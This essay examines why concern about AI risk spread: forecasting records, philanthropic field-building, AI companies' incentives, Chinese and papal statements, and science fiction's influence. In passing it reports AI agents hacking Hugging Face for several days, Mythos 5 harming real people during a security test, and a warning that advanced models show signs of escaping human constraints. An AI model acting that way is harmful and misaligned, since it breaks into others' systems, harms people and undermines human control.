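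### The forecasting record

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scores 18 months of predictions, including his own. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that steers people toward AI safety, so he isn't neutral either. He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

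An older set of forecasts points the same way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated various risks to humanity and made short-term predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
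| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most of a forecasting panel: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
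| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute: 2.3% chance from superforecasters, 8.6% from experts | July 2025 |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most people did, but still far underestimated progress in mathematics. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027. His revenue forecast may turn out too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

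"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's one-year forecasts with what happened. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was badly wrong only about Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than forecast. Forecasters can apparently predict AI progress fairly well over a single year, and most of the large errors were in longer-range forecasts.

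Forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated how fast green technology would advance, which suggests they were not simply gloomy about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

Some of the most worried forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over programming and then advances to superintelligence within 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later raised this to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on one software test by the middle of 2025, and the best model reached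 74.5%. Revenue grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario was too fast overall, but that error is small compared with a median forecast of 2054 for something that happened in 2026.

This good record is recent. *How We're Predicting AI*, a 2012 paper, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' dates varied widely and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. The paper found no support for the old joke that people always expect AI just before their own deaths, but some support for the one that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had collected the data, so people who worried about AI helped document how unreliable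 such dates were.

Someone who trusted the second joke in 2012 would have named a year between 2027 and 2037. That range no longer looks silly, given that in early 2026 Kokotajlo expected the full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. A forecast can turn out about right even if the reasoning behind it was worthless, so one success is not enough to judge a method by.

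The failure that Matthews mentions came from the Extropians. In 1995 seven of them, including the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, published their best estimates of when people would have indefinite biological lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. Nobody has either, and Matthews describes Tabarrok's review of their record as a case study of speculation "going badly wrong". The Extropians foresaw much of the AI debate, but they used much the same kind of reasoning to make badly wrong predictions about other technologies.

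The programmer Dan Luu took futurists from a list on Wikipedia, to avoid choosing only those who had been right, and scored predictions old enough to check. Ray Kurzweil, who has promoted the idea of superintelligent machines for decades, scored 7%. A critic could dispute how Luu graded individual predictions, but a score that low makes it hard to argue that bold thinkers about technology deserve trust in general, so AI forecasters have to be judged by their own predictions about AI.

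### Speed and danger

Almost all of these forecasts are about how capable AI would become or how much money it would make. The case for AI risk also depends on what goals the systems will have and whether people can stop them, and someone who correctly predicts the speed of progress could still be wrong about both.

Two people in 2015 could both have expected AI to solve famous maths problems within about a decade, while one thought such systems would kill everyone and the other thought they would cure cancer. Both would have been equally right so far, and no benchmark score could settle their disagreement about the danger. Accuracy about the speed of AI progress therefore doesn't give someone authority on its danger. If it did, the heads of AI companies would have a strong claim to that authority, but they disagree with one another about the danger.

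The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in its 2022 tournament on the 38 short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. The better forecasters were neither noticeably more nor noticeably less worried than the others. The questions also covered weapons and energy, so the comparison doesn't show what the people who foresaw AI progress in particular believed. But it doesn't support Matthews's hope that a group's short-term accuracy is a reason to trust its larger fears.

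*Futurism's Track Record*, a post on LessWrong, draws a similar distinction, based on impressions from reading old predictions rather than a systematic survey. In the author's view, respectable opinion nearly always underestimates what will become technically feasible, while futurists judge this far better but expect it too soon. Like everyone else, futurists seem to have little ability to predict a technology's long-term social consequences. If these impressions are right, people who worry about AI have a much better record on what is feasible than on what happens to humanity afterwards.

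The speed of AI progress still matters to the argument, because many people, including Matthews, dismissed the danger on the ground that the technology was too far off to think about. That objection has now failed. Whether the systems are dangerous is a separate question, and we learn more about it from experiments on their behaviour, such as the replays of Mythos 5's attack, than from any number of correct forecasts.

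### Whether the worry did any good

Replies to Matthews on the effective altruism forum also distinguished between predicting AI progress and affecting the risk. One reader had thought AI a "nothingburger" and a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 ludicrously optimistic. This reader now agrees that the AI safety community was right about progress and, if anything, expected it to be too slow. The reader said that whether the community had changed much about the risk was a different debate.

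Another reader argued that companies would have studied the insides of their models even without effective altruists, because customers don't want a black box. The reader could name no breakthrough from MIRI in 25 years or from Redwood in five, and thought effective altruists might have done more good by sticking to malaria nets and the welfare of caged hens. Defenders cited government safety institutes, outside testers such as METR and training programmes for new researchers, which people from the movement had helped to start or staff. A further commenter pointed out that this didn't answer the sceptic's questions, which were whether such bodies had made anyone safer and whether they would have appeared without the movement.

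henryaj goes further and suspects that the early worriers helped build what they feared. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. They meant it to make AI safer. It also turned language models from machines that continued a text into useful assistants, and so into products. Effective altruists were also among the first to work out that models improve predictably as they grow, which made it much less of a gamble to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one.

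According to the journalist Karen Hao, whom henryaj quotes, Amodei wanted OpenAI to use all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer for a single language model, although many colleagues doubted the idea would work. He later left to found Anthropic, which also built powerful models. henryaj compares him unfavourably with the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb and at first urged his colleagues to keep quiet. Szilard pressed the American government to build a bomb only when he believed that Germany was building one.

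henryaj admits that others might have done the same work a little later. The essay also assumes that the danger is real, since speeding up AI would otherwise need no apology. But it raises an awkward point about the forecasts. If people who predicted rapid progress then went to work on producing it, their success is partly that of people who carried out a plan, and it says less about how well they had reasoned beforehand. This doesn't affect someone like Todd, who was predicting other people's work.

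### Concern outside the subculture

By late 2026, AI risk had drawn the attention of the Chinese Communist Party and the Catholic Church, two institutions far removed from Californian conferences. If it appealed only to people who like thought experiments, it should not have spread that far.

On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay signed Qing Yuan, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). It warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also makes an argument familiar from Bostrom, that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even endanger human survival.

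All of that takes up one sentence. The same paragraph covers faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. The essay also objects to export controls and to a few rich countries holding 87% of large AI models. Its recommendations include keeping AI under human control at all times, but it suggests that countries cooperate first on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and climate warnings. *Qiushi*'s website ran a shorter version on 27 November that left out the recommendations and kept the sentence about human survival.

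The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs collected reactions to the essay in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers might take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for anyone to slow down. Some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

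The idea did not arise independently in China. David Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* translates a September *Global Times* report that relayed a warning by three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. In October Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, spoke at a governance forum in the Chinese city of Xiong'an. In Zhang's *Miailhe: If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?* (2026), an interview for Chinese readers, Miailhe attributes the 20% figure to the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He also says that a Chinese safety framework published in September names loss of control as a risk. Chinese officials may have weighed the argument carefully before adopting it, but their agreement is not an independent discovery of the danger. The argument is also useful to them, because a threat that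 no country can handle alone supports *Qiushi*'s case for global rules and against American export controls.

Pope Leo XIV has said less about extinction. On a flight back from France in September 2026, he told reporters that he was not "in panic mode" about an AI catastrophe but that "we can't just sit back", as Colleen Dulle reports in *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe* (2026). A month later he called for AI to be "disarmed". According to Hollie Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (2026), he was urging governments to move toward a ban on weapons that choose and attack human targets by themselves, and he wanted people to keep responsibility for decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.

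The Pope came closest to the worry about loss of control when he said that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". That remark applies to a faulty weapon as much as to a superintelligence. He told AI researchers at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was finding international institutions to put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press report *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026). Tegmark, who leads an organisation concerned with AI risk, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*. His praise shows that campaigners welcome the Pope as an ally, but the Pope's statements here don't commit him to their view of extinction.

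The sceptical forum reader thought the Pope would have spoken up without any AI safety movement, because films had already spread the idea and language models had since made it topical. The timing fits the explanation about language models better than it fits nerd-sniping. Both institutions were addressing systems that already existed, and both mostly discussed harms that don't require superintelligence. *Qiushi* includes a threat to human survival in a long list of dangers, and the Pope doesn't list extinction as a danger in these statements.

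## The case that funders, organisations and companies produced the attention

Donors had been funding work on AI risk for about twenty years by the time the Pope and the Chinese Communist Party spoke about AI. The sums were small at first and are now very large. Some critics think this spending explains the attention better than the subject's intellectual appeal or the evidence does. With enough money, a donor can hire researchers, train students and pay for reports until a subject that hardly anyone studied looks like an established field, a process funders call field-building.

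### How a donor builds a field

According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million in 2015. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. The next big donor was Open Philanthropy, whose money came mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, announced on 6 May that AI risk would be a major priority for the year.

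Karnofsky gave his reasons in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the same year. He saw at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. He thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall, but so few people were working to prevent one that extra money could make a difference. He also found few projects ready to receive a grant, and AI departments gave their researchers little incentive to start any. So he set out to bring more people into the field. His planned grants included academic centres, workshops and fellowships, and he called the fellowships "pipeline building".

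He warned that if Open Philanthropy paid people to think about the misuse of AI, they would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible. This is more or less the critics' argument, and the donor made it before giving out most of the money.

By the autumn, Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most of it, $5.5 million, went to launch a centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. A grant like that pays for research and gives doctoral students a respectable place to study the subject.

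Recruitment starts before the doctorate. Students form campus groups, take introductory courses from organisations such as BlueDot Impact, and apply for fellowships that pay them to try research. Prizes also reach people whom grant officers have never met. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about the future of AI. FTX went bankrupt two months later, and Beckstead, who had worked at the fund, wrote that it would probably never pay the prizes. Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023 and received 135 entries. It asked for challenges to its own views, so it was probably not trying to buy agreement, but the contestants still worked on questions a funder had chosen.

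People who stay in the field need jobs and somewhere to publish. 80,000 Hours runs a large board of vacancies. Much of the research appears on web forums without peer review, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field escaped academia's baggage by building its own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Donors also pay to reach politicians and the public. One funder recently hired a head of AI policy work in Washington. A Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement will spend $10 million on journalism about AI (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*).

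The funder with the new policy chief is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about 175 times the combined 2015 budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute.

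Its staff no longer wait for good proposals. They try to help create organisations they think should exist, and they press existing grantees to ask for more. They recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. They approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation. Other donors are involved too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research group, secured more than $30 million from several funders in 2025, partly for field-building.

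If a mathematician moves into AI safety through Tsimerman's institute, a grant will be part of the reason. If grants help draw in hundreds of people, the result could be a great deal of attention whether or not the danger is real, even if everyone involved is sincere. Students become researchers, researchers write papers, policy staff cite the papers, and journalists write about the policy. Their coverage brings in more students.

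Money has not been enough by itself, though. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them. Some shortage is natural when a budget nearly triples in a year, but the shortage suggests that large grants don't produce new AI safety researchers very quickly.

### A study of the community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied this process from outside, asking how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself. In their account, several overlapping groups have merged into one: effective altruists, people who study existential risk, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to effects on the distant future. They call the result an "epistemic community", meaning a group with clear shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge.

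Shazeda Ahmed described her team's sources in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. In 2022, when Ahmed was at Princeton, the team began looking at who was doing AI safety work, first at the FTX Future Fund. They also examined 80,000 Hours, and Ahmed interviewed people in the field. Most newcomers had studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy and physics. They had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*.

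The paper covers four mechanisms:

- Online community-building, which includes both web forums and career advice. 80,000 Hours told readers that AI risk was important, possible to work on and badly neglected, and then showed them the vacancies.
- Forecasting, which gives members dates to plan around.
- Research papers, which often circulate on the forums first, where others quickly build on them.
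- Prize competitions.

To show how these fit together, Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models, then spends evenings reading about how to make them safer. Eventually the student notices that the same community is influencing companies, universities, newspapers and governments. The researchers expect this influence to last because the community's members have spread through all of them.

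This is convincing as a description, and the funders' own announcements confirm much of it. On the podcast, Ahmed went further and claimed that hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropies caused the attention, saying that the subject would not have "catapulted into public attention" without them. The study is poorly suited to supporting that claim. The team started from a funder's list, so they were bound to find money behind the people they studied. They did not compare AI safety with a field that received similar sums and stayed obscure. They also chose not to examine researchers working on present harms such as bias, who have their own forums, conferences and grants. Most academic fields have something like the four mechanisms, including fields not considered fashionable.

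Ahmed is a critic of the field and described the release of ChatGPT as a marketing stunt. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's editors as writing that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in print. This critical perspective doesn't make the description wrong, and Ahmed found most of the interviewees "very earnest". But Ahmed attributes the surge in 2023 mainly to the release of ChatGPT, not to grants. People saw what it could do, and sceptics on the fringes of the community suddenly became worried.

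The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is a weak test of whether people leave when the grants stop. The field lost one of its richest backers for reasons that had nothing to do with AI, but it did not noticeably slow, and the community was "still going strong" when Ahmed and colleagues wrote about it. The test is weak because Open Philanthropy kept making grants and ChatGPT appeared less than three weeks after the bankruptcy.

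### What pulled researchers into cancer genes

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, the sociologist Joan Fujimura (1988) used interviews, documents and time spent in laboratories to explain how money and methods drew so many American cancer researchers to oncogenes. These are normal genes that have changed so that they cause cancer. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) listed 54 oncogene projects in 1983, with $5.5 million in funding, and 648 in 1987, with $103.2 million. The NIH had no oncogene category before 1983, so some of the growth may only be relabelling, but its spending on the wider area of genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose twelvefold in ten years.

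Fujimura's explanation is that researchers could adopt a theory and a set of methods together, as a package. They used the theory to choose which genes to look at, and the new techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA to study them. By the early 1980s a laboratory could buy a manual of recipes and order the materials by post. Walter Gilbert, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of reading DNA, assigned a gene to a student who had never done any sequencing, and after seven months the student had correctly read about 1,000 units of it.

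This mattered because young scientists need results quickly. They must finish a thesis, then win a grant, then secure a permanent post, so they look for what Fujimura calls "doable" problems. Most oncogene researchers published between two and fifteen articles a year. One graduate student in immunology changed subject after a professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." Fujimura says that by 1984 people were joining the bandwagon mainly because so many others already had.

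Funders had their own motives. Critics had attacked the National Cancer Institute for spending almost $1 billion on a cancer virus programme, and its director used the oncogene discoveries to defend the programme. He told Fujimura that congressmen would fall asleep if he tried to explain molecular genetics, but that he got their attention when he pointed at one of them and said that the two of them carried genes believed to cause cancer.

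AI safety now works in much the same way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned a vague worry into problems that machine-learning researchers could study, much as review articles by leading oncogene researchers had done for biologists. Karnofsky added a link to the paper to his essay in June 2016. Today a researcher can take an existing language model, change what it reads, run it many times and count what it does, as in the 2026 experiments on o3 and Mythos 5. Coefficient Giving will pay for the computing time and for salaries high enough to compete for the best people. A doctoral student could sensibly choose this work for the same reasons that the immunologist chose oncogenes.

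The comparison fails for the years before 2016, when there was no standard method to copy and hardly any money. Fujimura's account therefore can't explain why Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their readers took up the subject. Even in cancer research, the theory and techniques came before the big increase in funding. Fujimura also warns that other bandwagons may work differently, and that only studying them would show whether they do.

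One of the scientists Fujimura interviewed complained that newcomers avoid the fundamental problems, which are very hard, and add one small piece to a "well-plowed field". AI safety could go the same way, with plenty of papers on what is easy to measure in current models and few on whether people could control a much more capable one. That is a reason to worry about how researchers spend the money, but it is weak evidence about whether the problem is real. Many of the scientists who joined the bandwagon Fujimura described were looking after their careers, and they were still right about oncogenes, which several cancer drugs now target.

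### Whether AI companies gain from talk of extinction

A separate charge, aimed at AI companies rather than donors, is that they encourage talk of extinction because it is good for business. The law professor Ryan Calo made this charge in Undark in 2023, after company heads had signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. He asked why Dr Frankenstein was holding the pitchfork, and suggested two reasons.

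One reason is that a distant danger would cost companies less to address. Fixing the errors, bias, job losses and energy use of existing systems would be expensive and annoy shareholders, while Calo expected that addressing extinction would only mean paying for some vague white papers, workshops and university donations. The other is that the warning helps sell the product. If AI might end humanity, it must be very powerful, and any business without it will fear being left behind. "Doomsaying is great marketing," Calo wrote. It may also lead governments to choose rules the companies like, or to hold back from regulating for fear that China will get ahead. Altman signed the statement, but he had also warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if regulation became too burdensome.

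Calo knew many of the signers and thought most of them were sincere. That makes the charge harder to dismiss, because a company can profit from sincere beliefs just as well as from feigned ones, simply by promoting the employees and arguments that suit it. But many signers were academics or came from civil society and had no product to sell.

The usual reply is that warning of extinction would be a strange way to advertise, because anyone who believes that AI may kill everyone has a reason to want the industry shut down. A reader commenting on Calo's essay pointed out that if nobody developed AI, it would cause none of the present-day harms either, so the warning is a poor distraction from them. The companies also can't have invented the fear, because people were worrying about AI risk on mailing lists in the 1990s, before the companies existed. Musk put money and time into OpenAI partly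 because he was already worried.

Later events give both sides some support. By September 2026, outside researchers had investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the investigators was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. Anthropic published its own account of how Mythos 5 had affected real people during the British security test. A company might like customers to think its product is powerful, but it gains nothing obvious when they learn that the product breaks into other people's computers. But publishing such an account can earn trust, so Anthropic's openness doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

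These incidents also weaken Calo's argument that the companies were pointing at a hypothetical danger. Calo saw no obvious path from the models of 2023 to one that could form a hostile intent or escape every attempt to contain it. Neither incident involved a system like that, but they made the distant danger more like the present harms that Calo wanted companies to deal with, and companies have already had to answer for the incidents.

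The reply has a weakness too, because it assumes that someone will act on the warning. Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November 2026, even though three of its researchers had recently warned that AI could destroy humanity. So far, such warnings have not stopped investors from buying, and a company can issue them without much fear of being shut down. That fits Calo's claim that companies risk little by talking about extinction. It doesn't show that the talk brings in customers, who have a simpler reason to pay for AI, which is that it does useful work.

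Ahmed wrote in 2024 that the people who want to stop AI development were "not particularly well funded", at least compared with the rest of the field. The Future of Life Institute, which received money from Musk and published the pause letter, is a partial exception. If Ahmed is right, the companies and their investors may have influenced what people do about their fear of AI, but they didn't create it. People who own shares in AI companies fund research that makes models safer to sell, but a campaign to stop the models from being built threatens their wealth.

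That conflict of interest is growing. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of money, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on two stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, lists employees of the leading AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation among the sources of funding, and suspects that Moskovitz and other large donors also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If AI companies lost most of their value, the grants would shrink. If researchers then left the field, it would still be unclear whether they had come for the money, because the crash would probably also mean that AI had stalled, which would give them less to worry about.

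### Why the donors chose AI

Money can explain how a field grew once someone had decided to pay for it, but not why Moskovitz and Tuna chose to fund work on AI. They don't seem to support only exciting causes. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and its main donors would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion for extra work on malaria. The total includes $1 billion for 2026, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety that year.

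Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in September 2016, describes how he came to choose AI. He first heard about AI risk in 2007 and found it "fascinating and fun to discuss", but that wasn't enough to make him fund it, and he stayed sceptical for years. MIRI had no impressive endorsements from experts, and he took this to mean that the experts had strong objections they hadn't bothered to write down. In 2012 he published what he thought might be the best objection, that future AI could be a tool that answers questions rather than an agent that pursues goals.

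He changed his mind after finding no convincing objections. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco, got to know people who worked in AI, and learned that their colleagues mostly hadn't thought about the danger or were afraid of looking silly if they discussed it. After *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he read the criticisms and found none of them compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. He also learned more about the methods then succeeding in AI, which made agents look easier to build than he had assumed. This is roughly what the argument-and-evidence explanation would predict of someone who had felt the subject's appeal for seven years without acting on it.

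It is also Karnofsky's own account of his reasons, and parts of it fit the explanation based on intellectual appeal. He enjoyed the blogs where these ideas circulated and liked the community's style of reasoning. As his opinion of effective altruists rose, he became more willing to believe that they had thought their arguments through. He listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations about the whole plan.

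Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before publication and thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying for years with little success, though Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. When public figures praised it and Russell agreed that there was a real problem, Karnofsky's view of the subject changed more than it had at any other point. He found a familiar argument much more persuasive once respected people took it seriously. He could reasonably treat their reaction as evidence, since he had been waiting for experts to refute the idea. But if those people had praised the book because it was absorbing, its appeal would have influenced the donor indirectly.

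Karnofsky did try to check this before Open Philanthropy committed to AI as a priority. The organisation asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, made a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke to 25 people. Most were broadly supportive, but most had also spent little time on the question, and a few prominent researchers whom he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk.

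## What science fiction does to belief in AI risk

The AI researchers Karnofsky consulted had presumably all heard of *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film in which a military computer network called Skynet turns on the people who built it and sends killing machines after the survivors. Some critics think films like this make AI risk seem more likely than it is. Many people who work on AI risk complain instead that the films make it look too silly for a serious person to study. The films could have the first effect on some people and the second on others.

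### How a story could make the danger seem likelier

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just read about a plane crash will tend to overrate the danger of flying. Most people can remember a film in which a machine takes over the world, and that memory may have a similar effect even though nobody has seen it happen in real life. The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave use the term "synthetic experiences" for what audiences take away from fiction. In their account, people combine the facts and the invented parts of a story into a single mental picture, rather than keeping only the facts, and that picture affects how they understand real events.

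Judging a danger by what they remember can also lead people to underrate it. People in towns that have only had small floods tend to treat those as the worst that can happen, and they build where a large flood would reach. Nobody has lived through human extinction, so people are likely to underrate that risk too. A film about it might then correct only part of the error.

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* describes a more specific distortion, which he calls "good-story bias". If people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from television, films and novels, they will overrate futures that make good stories and underrate those that would bore an audience. His example of a boring future is one in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to replace it. He thinks this may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes fight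 off robots.

Correcting for good-story bias can lower the estimate of the total danger while raising the estimate of extinction risk. In an invented example, someone gives a 9% chance to a robot war that people win and a 1% chance to sudden extinction. After considering the bias, this person cuts the first figure to 3% and raises the second to 4%. The total falls from 10% to 7%, but the chance of extinction quadruples. The example shows why Bostrom says the correction might increase the probability of existential risks as a group.

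It is hard to say whether correcting for this bias should raise or lower estimates of AI risk. Films often show machines rising up and fighting a long war, which is a reason to judge that scenario less likely than it seems. A takeover that ends before anyone notices it would make a poor film, so people may be underrating it. The bias also gives some support to Kuhlemann's complaint about neglected risks, because harms that build up over decades rarely make good thrillers. But Bostrom only supposes that the bias exists and reports no test of it. He also says that the evidence on how people misjudge risks in general is ambiguous.

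Yudkowsky gave the best-known warning against using fiction as evidence, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he brought up advanced AI, he wrote, more than half the time people first responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He argued that "The movie is not believed, but it is cognitively available." Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date on which Skynet starts its nuclear war in *The Terminator*, but people would still ask whether a very intelligent AI hadn't led to nuclear war in the film, as if that war had really happened on another planet.

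He also objected that films lead people to skip most of the work of prediction, which is narrowing an enormous number of possible futures to a few that deserve attention. He measured this work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If there are 2^100 equally likely scenarios, it takes 98 bits to narrow them to four, and only a few more to be nearly certain which of the four is right. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one scenario without any of those 98 bits.

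Storytellers can't express uncertainty either. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero, boarding an alien spacecraft, carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A novelist has to choose one weapon, and every choice makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true.

Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. In a discussion about machine intelligence, someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

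So two of the people who did most to spread concern about AI also told their readers not to trust films about it. This is some evidence that they didn't knowingly base their case on fiction, though films and novels could still have influenced them without their noticing. Their warning also applies to sceptics. A person who dismisses AI risk because it sounds like *The Terminator* is also using a film as evidence, and a scriptwriter's choice of plot isn't evidence of how real machines will behave.

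### How a story could make the danger seem silly

In 1897 H. G. Wells complained that if a story-writer wrote about human extinction, every reviewer in London would call the theme "utterly impossible". A century later, films about murderous machines were so common that a scientist who raised the subject could sound like a science fiction fan. Academics depend on their colleagues' good opinion for jobs, grants and publication, so a young researcher might find the argument for AI risk convincing and still decide to work on something else.

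In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) say they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggest four historical reasons for this gap. One is that the idea first became popular as a science-fiction trope, and that news reports had recently relied on "sensationalist fictional depictions", which deterred some academics.

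Their other three reasons have nothing to do with films. Humanity's survival involves so many people that it is a difficult objective for any single researcher. Computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their inventions might do. Most of the relevant work also applied to smaller, more concrete safety problems, so researchers preferred to use those as examples. Critch and Krueger don't say how many academics the films put off, or how the four reasons compare. Karnofsky had also heard that AI researchers were afraid of looking silly, but that fear could have had causes other than films.

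Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Future of Life Institute's Futures programme, makes a similar complaint about journalists. She says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". She thinks the image misleads people because real AI systems aren't malevolent.

People who campaign against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, have had the same trouble. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events for *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*. She wrote in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that most of the references to science fiction came from the media and independent bloggers. She also noticed that people in the debate used the silliness of these references to ease tension in an argument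 or to joke with opponents. This may help in a heated meeting, but it won't help persuade outsiders that the subject is serious.

The films also misstate the argument. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), careful writers on superintelligence stress the danger of an AI that is indifferent to people, while the popular image is of one that hates them. Bostrom's paperclip machine, for example, doesn't hate people. A reader who finds the idea of a hateful computer absurd is right, but hasn't yet considered Bostrom's argument. However, the same paper points out that Hawking and his co-authors, who were worried about AI, used films to illustrate their meaning in 2014.

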